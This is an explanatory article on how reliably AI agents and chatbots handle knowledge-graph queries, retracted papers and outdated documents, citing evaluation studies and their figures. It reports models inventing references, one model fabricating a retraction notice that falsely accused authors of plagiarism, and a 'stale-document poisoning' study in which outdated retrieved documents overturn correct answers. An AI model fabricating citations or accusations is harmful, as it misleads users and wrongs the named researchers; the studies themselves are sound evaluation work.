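A checker that relies on Wikipedia needs stored text about each claim. Other checkers use an ontology, a set of general rules such as "only a person can have a date of birth". Developers apply these rules to AI agents that search a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. The agent is a language model that can run searches itself. It turns a question into a query in the SPARQL language and reports the results. A query can run without an error and still answer the wrong question, so the checker tests whether the query fits the graph's ontology.

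### How one check works

UniProt publishes an ontology for the graph version of its protein database. In it, a link called "disease" may run only from a disease annotation (a note about a protein) to a disease. The permitted starting point is called the link's domain, and the permitted end point is its range.

Suppose a user asks which diseases involve a certain protein, and the agent searches for a "disease" link that starts at the protein itself. The check has four steps:

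1. The program reads the query and finds a "disease" link starting at a protein.
2. It looks up the link in the ontology and finds that the domain is "disease annotation".
3. It checks whether the ontology lists proteins as a kind of disease annotation. It doesn't, so the program flags the query.
4. The agent receives a message naming the broken rule and tries again. A correct query goes from the protein to its disease annotation, and from there to the disease.

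Other rules flag a query that puts one thing in two incompatible categories, or that uses a link or category missing from the ontology.

In *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, Allemang and Sequeda (2024) tested such rules with GPT-4 on questions about business data. Checking and repairing the queries raised the share of correct answers from 54% to about 73%, and another 8% ended as "unknown". These figures don't show how often the rules flagged a query that was already correct. Allemang and Sequeda also acknowledge that step 3 makes a form of closed-world assumption, in which the program treats two categories as separate if the ontology doesn't list one as part of the other.

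### Three kinds of ontology compared

Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, counted both the wrong answers that such checks flag and the correct ones. They compared three kinds of ontology:

- **Curated:** the ontology that the graph's publishers provide, used unchanged.
- **Data-derived:** a summary, compiled by a program, of which links the data contain between which kinds of things. It leaves out combinations that occur fewer than five times.
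- **Written by a language model:** Claude Opus 5.5 wrote these from the same summary and a sample of entries. For some versions, the researchers masked the names so that the model could not easily recall UniProt's published ontology.

Seven models answered 210 questions about UniProt three times each, and 3,383 of the 4,410 answers contained a query that the checks could process. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the result of a query prepared in advance. They also ran the checks on 9,753 queries that they had deliberately damaged and 3,630 correct ones. They registered their main comparisons on UniProt before running the test questions and treated results from other graphs as exploratory.

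| Source of the check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Damaged queries flagged | Correct queries flagged | Median tokens per retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 60.1% | 15.0% | 66,000 |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% | 28,000 |
| Model-written, three versions | 6.7–43.4% | 3.2–24.3% | 54.5–69.6% | 1.2–29.4% | 42,000–65,000 |
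| Model-written from masked names, three versions | 5.0% | 1.8% | 55.2–56.4% | 1.2–1.3% | Not run |
| No ontology: flag any query that returns nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% | 79.2% | 0.0% | Not given |

Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, largely determine the price of a retry. Setting up the checks cost little. The curated ontology was free to use because UniProt had already paid for it, and each version that Claude wrote cost less than a dollar. The researchers did not record how long the data-derived ontology took to build.

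The percentages imply that the curated check flagged about 99 wrong answers and 480 correct ones. About 15.5% of all answers were wrong, so random flags would have been right at that same rate. The curated check's flags were right 17.1% of the time, which is hardly better. The data-derived check's flags were right about 30% of the time, but it missed more than nine in ten wrong answers.

The damaged queries make all of these checks look more useful than they are. Most of these queries returned nothing, so an agent could have caught 79% of them by retrying whenever a search came back empty. Real mistakes, however, nearly always returned plausible results.

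In the registered comparisons, the curated ontology flagged 8.6 percentage points more of the correct queries than the data-derived one, and 15.7 points more than the masked versions. The data-derived ontology had a built-in advantage because it came from the data that the queries searched and could not flag any pattern that occurred there at least five times.

Ontologies written by a model vary widely. Claude's third unmasked version flagged far more wrong answers than the other two, but also far more correct ones. Versions by the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B flagged about 60% of the correct queries on average.

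Allemang and Sequeda's eight rules, applied to the same UniProt answers, flagged 88% of the wrong ones and 90% of the correct ones. Much of this result is probably due to two rules that require readable names in the output, because these agents submitted database identifiers. The other six rules flagged 35% of the wrong answers and 22% of the correct ones.

The harm done by a false rejection depends on what happens after the flag. In this study, the agent got one chance to reconsider. When the curated check flagged answers, agents corrected 28 wrong ones and changed five correct ones to wrong ones. An output filter that blocked every flagged answer would have withheld nearly five correct answers for each wrong one.

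### When an ontology disagrees with its own data

A check based on a curated ontology can reject correct answers when the ontology doesn't match the data it describes. The ontology of Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, omits four properties that each appear between 15,032 and 90,295 times in the database. A check that requires every property to be in the ontology will flag any correct answer that uses one of these four. Among the six models with enough correct answers to compare, the check against the curated ontology flagged 23% to 63% of correct answers on Rhea and 15% to 19% on UniProt.

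UniProt's ontology contradicts its data in smaller ways. It specifies that the wavelength at which a light-sensitive protein absorbs the most light be stored as a floating-point number, the format computers use for decimals, but all 139 stored values are integers. It also limits five other properties to one value per entry, but some entries have two.

The mismatch was greatest in a private graph of nearly a billion facts, where 94% of the facts used different identifiers from the ontology, mostly renamed versions of its terms. The curated check flagged 56% to 73% of correct answers, depending on the model. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms to the names in the data, it flagged 70% to 85%. Orzechowski and colleagues don't explain the rise, but matching the names may have allowed the check to apply more of the ontology's rules.

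Two annotators examined 32 correct answers that the curated checks had flagged on four public graphs. They agreed on the cause in 28 cases. In 17, the query used a term missing from the ontology, and in the other 11, the checker applied a closed-world reading. None involved a contradiction like the one over wavelengths, so such contradictions probably cause few false rejections.

The closed-world cases arise because the checker uses the rules for a purpose they were not written for. In the standard language for ontologies, a rule that only people have birth dates lets a program conclude that anything with a birth date is a person. The checker instead treats this rule as a requirement, so it flags a correct query for Ada's birth date if nobody has recorded that Ada is a person.

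### How much of the disagreement is due to age

These 11 cases come from the ontology's design, because the same rules would have caused them on the day it was published. Age could explain at most the other 17 of the 28 cases (61%), and probably explains fewer. A term may be missing because the publishers added it to the data later, or because they never put it in the ontology. *Ontology-Compliant Knowledge Graphs* (2026) lists human error, design choices and newer versions as causes of such mismatches. Rhea's documentation describes the four missing properties, so its publishers knew about them. Finding the share caused by age would require comparing the date each term entered the data with the ontology's release history, which Orzechowski and colleagues did not do.

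Gene Ontology's rules about which species can have which functions illustrate both causes. Deegan, Dimmer and Mungall (2010), in *Formalization of taxon-based constraints to detect inconsistencies in annotation and ontology development*, describe how the project deliberately started with rules that were too strict and loosened them when they flagged correct annotations. The first rule for photosynthesis allowed only green plants and bacteria. Existing annotations showed that it also had to allow archaea and Euglenozoa, a group of single-celled organisms. The checks also flagged a virus gene that does encode part of the photosynthetic machinery, but the curators kept the rule and chose to ignore such flags.

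More recent violations have similar causes. Tawfiq, Kulmanov and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Evaluating completeness, coherence, and consistency of genome-scale function annotations*, applied the rules to curated annotations of six bacteria. One rule restricted a form of gene regulation to viruses, although researchers know that the bacterium *E. coli* uses it too, and updating the rule would fix that. The rules also flagged annotations of disease-causing bacteria whose proteins affect processes in the host, such as the multiplication of immune cells. These annotations were correct, but a newer version of the same rules would still flag them because the processes take place in the host, not in the bacterium.

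The rules also caught what looks like a real error. A curator had linked a bacterial protein to a structure that bacteria don't have, citing a paper that never mentions it.

### Rules from experts or rules from data

Deriving the rules from current data avoids some of this delay, but mistakes in the data then carry over into the rules. Falda, Lavezzo and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Functional Taxonomy from protein annotations and taxa*, built a program that uses existing annotations to work out which functions a group of species can have. They were surprised that it accepted a response to abscisic acid as a possible function in mammals, because they knew the compound as a plant hormone. They then learned that recent research had found that it regulates blood sugar in mammals. A rule based on older knowledge could have rejected this correct finding.

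The same program treated nervous system development as possible in a group of yeasts because of a single annotation of a *Candida albicans* protein. Gene Ontology's curated rules ruled this out for baker's yeast, which belongs to the same group. However, the curated rules covered only 30% of Gene Ontology's terms, while the program's rules covered 94%.

Requiring a pattern to appear several times before accepting it keeps out isolated errors. Orzechowski and colleagues' minimum of five would have excluded a pattern that occurred only in the *Candida* annotation. The same minimum would also flag the first four records of any new kind of fact. In their tests on real answers, a minimum of 2 or 20 made no difference, but the questions followed seven fixed templates and may have included few rare patterns.

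Requiring a minimum number of occurrences does not remove an error that automatic copying has spread to thousands of entries. Outdated property names can survive in the same way. *An Error Taxonomy for Property Graph Data* (2026) describes graphs that contain both outdated and updated property names because nobody converted the old entries. An ontology derived from such a graph would accept both names, so a query using only the old name would pass the check but miss all the newer entries.

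An ontology derived from data also goes out of date if nobody rebuilds it. *SPARQL-LLM* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks queries against a schema generated from the data. One of its tools is meant for data that change often, but the system indexes the schema only when developers first deploy it. Unless they repeat this step, the system will flag correct queries that use newer links. When Orzechowski and colleagues tested the system's checker, it flagged 5.5% of wrong answers and 6.5% of correct ones, no better than chance.

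Checking answers against both a curated and a data-derived ontology flagged only three more wrong answers than checking against the curated one alone, and it flagged 28 more correct ones. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest that publishers instead use a summary of the data to find gaps in their ontology before each release. Developers can also put an ontology in the agent's instructions. On UniProt, models given the data-derived ontology were 2.1 percentage points more accurate than models given the curated one, but they had no such advantage on Rhea.

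### What rules about form cannot detect

A query can obey every rule in an ontology and still answer a different question from the one the user asked. In one of the study's invented examples, a user asks who founded Dublin and the agent searches for people born there. The search links people to a place, as the ontology requires, so it passes every check. Of the damaged queries, 245 changed only the meaning, for example by replacing a minimum with a maximum. The curated, data-derived and masked ontologies caught none of them. A language model that also read the question caught all 41 that it judged. On real answers, however, acting on such a model's flags corrected 40 wrong answers and spoiled 83 correct ones.

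These rules can't detect a retracted finding either. Suppose UniProt links a protein to a disease because of a paper that is later retracted. The link still runs from a disease annotation to a disease, so a query that returns it passes. The study would also have counted the answer as correct, because the prepared query would return the same link from the same graph. Its error rates therefore measure only how faithfully agents report what the graph contains.

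Checking only the form has an advantage when curators add a newly discovered link between a protein and a disease. The existing rules accept the link immediately, whereas a checker with an old copy of the facts would find no support for it. However, the ontology must already have terms for the discovery, and Gene Ontology at first lacked them for the SIRT5 discovery.

An agent would have to look up the evidence behind each result to detect a withdrawn finding. UniProt's ontology links publications to their errata and has a category for cautions about possible errors, so an agent could search for these warnings before reporting an answer.

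## Language models asked about retracted papers

A language model answering from memory is limited to what it learned from a fixed set of training data. It can report a retraction only if that data mentioned the retraction and the model learned which paper the mention referred to.

Training data often includes a retracted paper without any mention of the retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific texts that developers use to train language models. It estimates that peS2o contains about 12,200 of them, or nearly a third. Among papers in health and biology, the share was almost half. For 115 of 145 papers examined more closely (79%), nothing in peS2o mentioned the retraction. Developers also train on news and other web pages, so a model is more likely to learn about a retraction that caused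 a scandal than about an obscure one. The main tests of what models have learned therefore use famous papers.

### Papers and claims judged by ChatGPT

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) selected 217 papers from about 57,000 that had been retracted or questioned, choosing those with the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Journals had retracted most of the 217, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or public criticism.

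In September 2024, researchers gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the title and abstract of each of 217 papers and asked it to rate the research on the four-star scale of the UK's national research assessment. The version they used dated from July 2024, and its training data ended in October 2023. They repeated each request 30 times, and none of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. For 73% of the papers, the average rating fell between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). The age of the training data explains little of this, because only eight of the papers first attracted serious concerns after October 2023.

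Thelwall and colleagues did not ask ChatGPT about retractions, and Thelwall told Khedkar, in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, that a typical user wouldn't either. The model may therefore have learned about some of the retractions without using the information. It could respond to a retraction notice in its input. Two of the abstracts originally collected turned out to be retraction notices, and ChatGPT gave those papers average ratings of 1.01 and 1.13 stars. Thelwall and colleagues left both out of the 217.

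In a second test, the researchers took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the same model ten times whether each was true. They excluded papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical breaches, since their findings may be sound.

| ChatGPT 4o-mini's answer | Share of 610 answers |
|---|---|
| True or probably true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true | 13.0% |
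| Controversial or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not established or not supported | 21.6% |
| False | 1.1% |

One claim the model endorsed was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah. The species is based on a single fossil that turned out to be a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012, so this is a clear false acceptance. Most of the other claims are harder to judge. "Unsupported" would usually be the right verdict, but only about a third of the answers expressed that much doubt.

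The model's replies consistently cast doubt on five claims. Three of these concerned COVID-19 (ivermectin, face masks and vaccination). The training data probably contained many corrections on these subjects, or OpenAI may have added safeguards. Replies about another five claims varied between attempts, with at least one describing the claim as true and at least one describing it as unproven or untrue.

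ChatGPT 4o-mini often endorsed retracted claims in Thelwall and colleagues' test. They didn't ask it about comparable claims from sound papers, so the test doesn't show whether it endorsed retracted claims less often than others.

### Asking whether a paper has been retracted

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models from 2025 directly whether papers had been retracted. He used open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran them without web access. He tested them on 161 of the same famous papers, all retracted before October 2023, early enough for the news to reach the models' training data.

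| Model | Retractions recognised, out of 161 | Retractions denied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 88% |

All three models recognised the same 14 retractions. Independent guesses at these rates would have coincided on fewer than one, so the correct answers were not just luck. But combining the models helps little, because all three missed 125 of the papers (78%).

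When a model answered that a paper had not been retracted, its stated reason was often that nothing in the title and abstract indicated a retraction. This is closed-world reasoning applied to very little text, since the model answered "no" instead of "unknown" when the title and abstract contained no notice. Thelwall may have encouraged this by instructing the models to answer from the title and abstract and allowing only yes or no. A prompt that asked what the model had learned about the paper elsewhere, and accepted "don't know", might have produced fewer denials.

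Even when the models correctly identified a paper as retracted, they often named the wrong journal and usually gave partly or completely wrong reasons for the retraction. Gemma 3, for example, correctly identified a paper on superconductivity as retracted but mentioned data fabrication. The journal's notice instead described misreported materials, measurements and data processing, and doubts about the electrical resistance data.

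### Many missed retractions, few false alarms

Thelwall also asked the three models about 34,070 sound papers from eight MDPI journals. Given the full text, they made 55 false claims of retraction (40 from GPT OSS and 15 from Gemma 3), or 0.11% of the roughly 49,000 usable answers. Nearly half of the replies gave no answer or ignored the required format. Given only the title and abstract, they made 28 false claims, or 0.06% of usable answers.

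On this question, the models' false acceptance rate was above 80% and their false rejection rate was close to zero. A program with no knowledge that always answered "not retracted" would have a false rejection rate of exactly zero, and the three models behaved much like it. Thelwall downloaded the MDPI papers in December 2025, so some were probably newer than the models' training data, but "not retracted" was still the correct answer for them.

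The low false rejection rate doesn't make the few warnings trustworthy either, because retracted papers are so rare. Suppose a developer uses such a model to screen 100,000 papers, of which 60 are retracted, the rate in PubMed. The three models together recognised about 15% of the famous retractions and raised false alarms on 0.06% of sound papers when they saw only the title and abstract. At those rates, the results would be:

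| Screening 100,000 papers (invented collection) | Flagged as retracted | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted | 9 | 51 |
| Sound | 57 | 99,883 |

Only nine of the 66 warnings would be right, or about one in seven. The screening would be correct for 99.89% of the papers, slightly worse than the 99.94% for the program without any knowledge. The real result would probably be worse, because most retracted papers are less famous than the 161 in the test.

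Some of the false alarms looked convincing. For one sound mathematics paper, a model invented a detailed retraction notice that falsely accused the paper's authors of plagiarism, listed three works they had supposedly copied and named the wrong journal.

Models are not always so slow to reject a paper. When Thelwall asked the same three whether the MDPI papers contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma 3 answered yes for at least 97% of the papers in every journal. GPT OSS did so for 58% to 95%, depending on the journal, and DeepSeek R1 for 58% to 86%. Thelwall checked errors reported in 30 papers and found only two cases that were plausible and more than minor. An output filter built on this question would block most of the literature, while one built on the retraction question would block almost nothing. Neither result says much about the papers. (Models can also wrongly reject true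 reports of events that happened after their training.)

### Checking a reference list with a chatbot

An author might paste a whole reference list into a chatbot and ask which papers journals have retracted. Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas and his colleagues tried this in 2025 with 21 chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, their list of 132 publications had three parts:

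- the 50 most cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else in Retraction Watch's ranking
- his 50 most cited papers that journals had not retracted
- 32 papers by other researchers named J. Boldt.

On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes, or about ten papers per list. At that rate, even a chatbot that caught half of the retracted papers would have been wrong in nearly 30% of its warnings.

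These false alarm rates are far higher than the 0.06% to 0.11% for the MDPI papers, probably because of the list. Boldt's name appears in many articles about retractions, so a model can learn to associate the name with retraction without learning which papers were retracted. The fourfold difference in false alarm rates between his sound papers and his namesakes' papers fits this explanation. A warning based on the author's reputation could help a careful reader, but it does not show whether a journal withdrew a particular paper.

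The answers also changed over time. Three months later, Metze's team retested seven of the chatbots with the original prompt and a shorter one. Some replies were now hedged, for example describing a paper as "worth double-checking". Metze considers such replies useless in practice. They are closer to "unknown" than a confident denial is, but the author still has to look up the same papers.

### A label in the text works better than memory

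The models in these tests did much better when the text they were given said that the paper was retracted. Three papers in Thelwall's MDPI collection had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full texts of these papers, the three models answered correctly in eight of nine cases.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* includes a more systematic test, though it used corrections to European Union laws instead of retractions. In October 2026, it showed five models 59 pairs of passages, one with an error and one with the official correction, and asked which applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and naming the law made no difference. When each passage was dated and labelled as the original or the correction, Mistral Small 3.2, Mistral Medium 3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B chose correctly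 99% to 100% of the time. The much smaller Mistral 7B did so 65% of the time.

The labelled task is easy because the label almost reveals the answer. The results suggest that a tool that fetches papers could handle most retractions if it also fetched the retraction notices and showed them to the model. They don't show whether adding labels to training data would help a model that later answers from memory.

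### Tools that search for papers

Search gives a tool access to newer information, but the results depend on the collection it searches. In a 2025 test that MIT Technology Review described and beSpacific excerpted, four search-based research tools answered questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit referred to five of the papers, Perplexity to 11, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17 and Consensus to 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. In a repeat test that August, it cited only five of the retracted papers. Other changes to the product may have contributed, but the drop shows how much a tool can improve without a better language model.

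A tool can also find an article but deliver an outdated copy. Librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center looked up a retracted article in SciSpace, another research tool, and found no warning. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* reports that the PDF appeared to be the original version, without a watermark or notice. A model that reads this PDF, like a researcher with an old download, would find no sign in it that the article had been retracted.

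The largest comparison of tools comes from Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, published in May 2026. Between June and September 2025, they tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five recent ones. For each paper, they asked every tool to:

1. give an overview of publications on the paper's topic
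2. list relevant articles on the topic
3. summarise the paper
4. state whether it had been retracted
5. explain why it had been retracted.

A tool passed for a given paper only if it handled all five requests correctly. Calling the paper "controversial" was not enough. The third column below shows how many papers each tool included without a warning in its answers to the first two requests. The last column shows how many ratings changed when the researchers repeated a question.

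| Tool, mid-2025 | Papers passed, out of 15 | Included without warning, out of 15 | Ratings that changed, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The three research tools, at the bottom of the table, did not get a passing result for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of them rely on fixed databases that their developers don't regularly synchronise with PubMed or publishers' records. Perplexity and Copilot, which are built around web search, did better than the research tools but no better than the other general chatbots. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of searching, because it grouped the tools by purpose and the other chatbots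 may also have searched the web for some answers.

With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little. A low number in the third column may also only mean that the tool never found the papers and so couldn't recommend them. The failures on direct questions are harder to excuse, since the fifth request presupposes that the paper has been retracted. A tool that had missed the retraction until then had a strong hint to look again.

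Search tools are also better at flagging retractions of well-known papers. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay reports trying several tools with a question based on a well-publicised retracted paper about mentorship in science. Ai2 ScholarQA flagged the retraction, as did one mode of Elicit and the "Deep Research" modes of general chatbots. SciSpace, Undermind, scite's assistant and Primo's assistant summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction. Ai2 ScholarQA had given no warning for any of the 17 retracted papers it used in the other test, so how a tool handles one famous retracted paper is a poor guide to how it handles ordinary ones.

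### Asking for the study behind a finding

Warnings were more common when researchers asked chatbots to name a specific study. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that ...?" and posed them to ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-v3.

ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and pointed out the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the paper gives both numbers), so more than a third had no warning. Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers and gave a warning in 32, less than half. Both did far better than ChatGPT 4o-mini in the rating test. ChatGPT-4o may have been searching the web, since some of its answers to similar questions about sound papers included links.

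DeepSeek-v3 used only one retracted paper and gave no warning about it. It invented references in 82 of its 93 answers, so the low count doesn't show that it was cautious. None of the three chatbots described any of 20 sound papers as retracted, although DeepSeek-v3 invented references in its answers about all 20.

### Evidence from late 2026

Nearly all of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have published a large test of models released since mid-2026. The most recent evidence is two examples from October 2026. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on whether soy labels affect taste. It recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink that the journal had retracted in April 2017. Asked for a trustworthy article on TIGIT, a protein that regulates immune responses,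 it recommended a 2015 paper that the journal had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data.

McIntosh and Agrawal don't name the version of ChatGPT or report how many questions they tried. Their examples show that the problem had not disappeared by October 2026, but not whether it had become rarer.

### A score for citing retracted papers

Developers could follow the problem from one model to the next if their tests measured it. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a "retraction-aware score" for AI systems that generate and evaluate scientific hypotheses:

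score = 1 − U / max(1, S)

U is the number of retracted papers that the system cites as support without a warning, and S is the number of citations that support a claim. The "max" prevents division by zero when an answer has no such citations. A program can look up retractions in Retraction Watch and Crossref data, but someone still has to judge what each citation is for.

Suppose a system writes a literature review with 20 citations that support claims, and two of them are to retracted papers that it presents as valid. The score is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. If the review also mentions a third retracted paper as an example of fraud, the score stays the same, because that citation doesn't support a claim.

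Chauhan warns that a high score can be misleading. Retracted papers are so rare that a system citing widely from the literature may often score about 0.998 without checking for retractions. The score is informative on contested questions and in fields with many fraudulent papers, but averaging over all questions would hide failures there. If a system scores 1.00 on 95 routine questions and 0.60 on five contested ones, its average is 0.98, even though two fifths of its supporting citations on the contested questions are to retracted papers. Developers should therefore report results on contested questions separately.

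A high average score can also hide errors. An answer with no citations scores a perfect 1.00, even if it endorses the forged cheetah species. Invented references don't count as retracted, so they add to S and raise the score. If each of the 93 answers in the stem-cell test counted as one supporting citation, Grok 3 would score about 0.60, ChatGPT-4o about 0.70 and DeepSeek-v3, which invented most of its references, about 0.99.

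False rejections don't affect the score, so a system that attached a retraction warning to every paper, including the sound ones by Boldt and his namesakes, would score 1.00. To detect this, a test would need to include sound papers, preferably by the same authors as the retracted ones, and report how many the system wrongly flagged.

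## Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, found that language models often abandoned answers they had right after they read an outdated document. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's newer knowledge to make up for outdated documents in its store.

The dataset contains 317 reversals, or questions whose correct answer has changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. One medical reversal concerns beta-blockers, which doctors once routinely prescribed after a heart attack even to patients whose hearts still pumped well. Each reversal has a current answer and a superseded one, each supported by a very short document that gives little more than a year and a recommended approach. Each document is drawn from an official source with a date.

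### One reversal in full

Ahmed and colleagues' example of the problem is *Chevron* deference, a rule that governed how US courts reviewed federal agencies' decisions. The Supreme Court set it out in a 1984 case about the Clean Air Act. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the law was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read the law differently.

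The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron* on 28 June 2024. Judges must now use their own independent judgment, and they may not defer to an agency simply because a law is ambiguous. A test item on this reversal could look like this (invented wording):

- Question: If a federal law is ambiguous, must a court accept the agency's permissible reading?
- Current answer: No, the court must decide for itself what the law means.
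- Superseded answer: Yes, the court must defer to the agency.
- Up-to-date document: Documentation from 2024, recommending that courts use independent judgment.
- Outdated document: Documentation from 1984, recommending that courts defer to permissible agency readings.

The outdated document is still right for some questions, such as what courts had to do in 2010. The U.S. Supreme Court also left in place earlier rulings that particular agency actions were lawful, including the clean-air ruling in *Chevron* itself. A checker that deleted everything based on *Chevron* would therefore reject some correct claims.

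### Two measures

The first measure is the share of correct answers that an outdated document overturns:

P = W / N

N is the number of questions that a model answers correctly without any document. W is the number of those that it no longer answers correctly after reading the outdated document. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, answered 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly without a document. In one version of the test, 39 of these answers became wrong or unclear, so P = W/N was 39/51, or 76%. P excludes questions that the model got wrong without a document, because the outdated document didn't cause those errors.

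The second measure is the change in a model's reliance on the same document once it has expired:

G = R(valid) − R(expired)

R is the share of questions on which the model gives the document's answer, and G is R for valid documents minus R for expired ones. If a model gives the document's answer for 48 of 50 documents while they are valid and for 41 of 50 after they expire, G is 0.96 − 0.82 = 0.14. G is 1 if the model always gives the document's answer while the document is valid and never after it expires, and 0 if expiry doesn't change how often the model gives that answer.

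### How often correct answers changed

The prompt's wording made a large difference. Ahmed and colleagues varied a label calling the document the "most current" and the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation." The table gives P for medical questions.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B (53 questions) | Qwen2.5 7B (51 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Document and year only | 30% | 37% |
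| Labelled "most current" | 34% | 61% |
| Instruction to follow the document | 66% | 75% |
| Label and instruction | 66% | 76% |

The higher rates partly measure instruction-following, since the prompt instructed the model to disregard its prior knowledge. The 30% and 37% rates are better evidence of misplaced reliance on the document, because those prompts didn't instruct the models to prefer it.

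Obeying the instruction can also help. When the researchers kept it but supplied the up-to-date document, none of the correct medical answers became wrong, and six open-weight models corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes. The models thus followed outdated documents somewhat less often than current ones, but still far too often to protect a user.

Larger models were no safer overall. This table gives P for all four fields, with the instruction in the prompt:

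| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

The newest model in the study, an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, answered 83 medical questions correctly without help. One outdated document overturned 74 of these answers (89%). The rate was much lower in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), but the software and policy samples are too small to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 30%.

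Being able to label a document as outdated did not prevent the error either. In a separate test, the two small models labelled each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When instructed to follow the document, it still gave a wrong or unclear answer to 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without the document.

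### How fresh the documents must be

Models need documents because their own knowledge is out of date. All 12 models in the main study did worse on recent medical reversals than on 33 that had been settled for years. Qwen2.5 7B scored 97% on the settled reversals and 61% on the recent ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% and 87%. The recent questions may also have been harder.

Whether a document helps on average depends on how many answers it corrects when it is current and how many it spoils when it is outdated. Suppose each question comes with one document, and a share q of the documents are current. Supplying them raises the number of correct answers if

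q > lost / (gained + lost)

This rule gives the following thresholds for the medical results. They are based on the assumptions that an outdated document never corrects a wrong answer and that GPT-5.5 would correct all of its few mistakes if given a current document.

| Model | Correct without a document | Gained with current documents | Lost with outdated documents | Share that must be current |
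|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51 | 35 | 39 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55 | 32 | 47 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 23 | 58 | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 4 at most | 74 | 95% |

A model that knows more has less to gain from a document and more to lose. An unchanged document store that helped a weak model could therefore harm the newer model that replaces it. These thresholds apply only to questions whose answers have changed, because an old document does no such harm on the many others.

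### A date compared with a stated end of validity

The outdated and up-to-date documents recommend different things, so the results so far can't show whether time affects a model's answer at all. For 50 reversals, official sources give the time when the earlier recommendation stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues showed four models the same old document twice, once with a question date before that time and once with a date after it. The rest of the prompt, including the two answer choices, stayed the same.

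In the *Chevron* example, a model would read the 1984 rule and answer as of March 2024, when "yes" was correct, and again as of March 2025, when "no" was. In two further versions, the prompt also gave the date on which the rule ended, either in a sentence or in a small table. The results show G in percentage points:

| Model | Question date only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
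|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

When the two large models had only the question date, they switched from the old answer to the new one on six and seven of the 50 reversals. With the expiry date, they switched on 47 to 50. The small models improved much less, so storing expiry dates would not be enough for a checker that uses one of these models as its judge.

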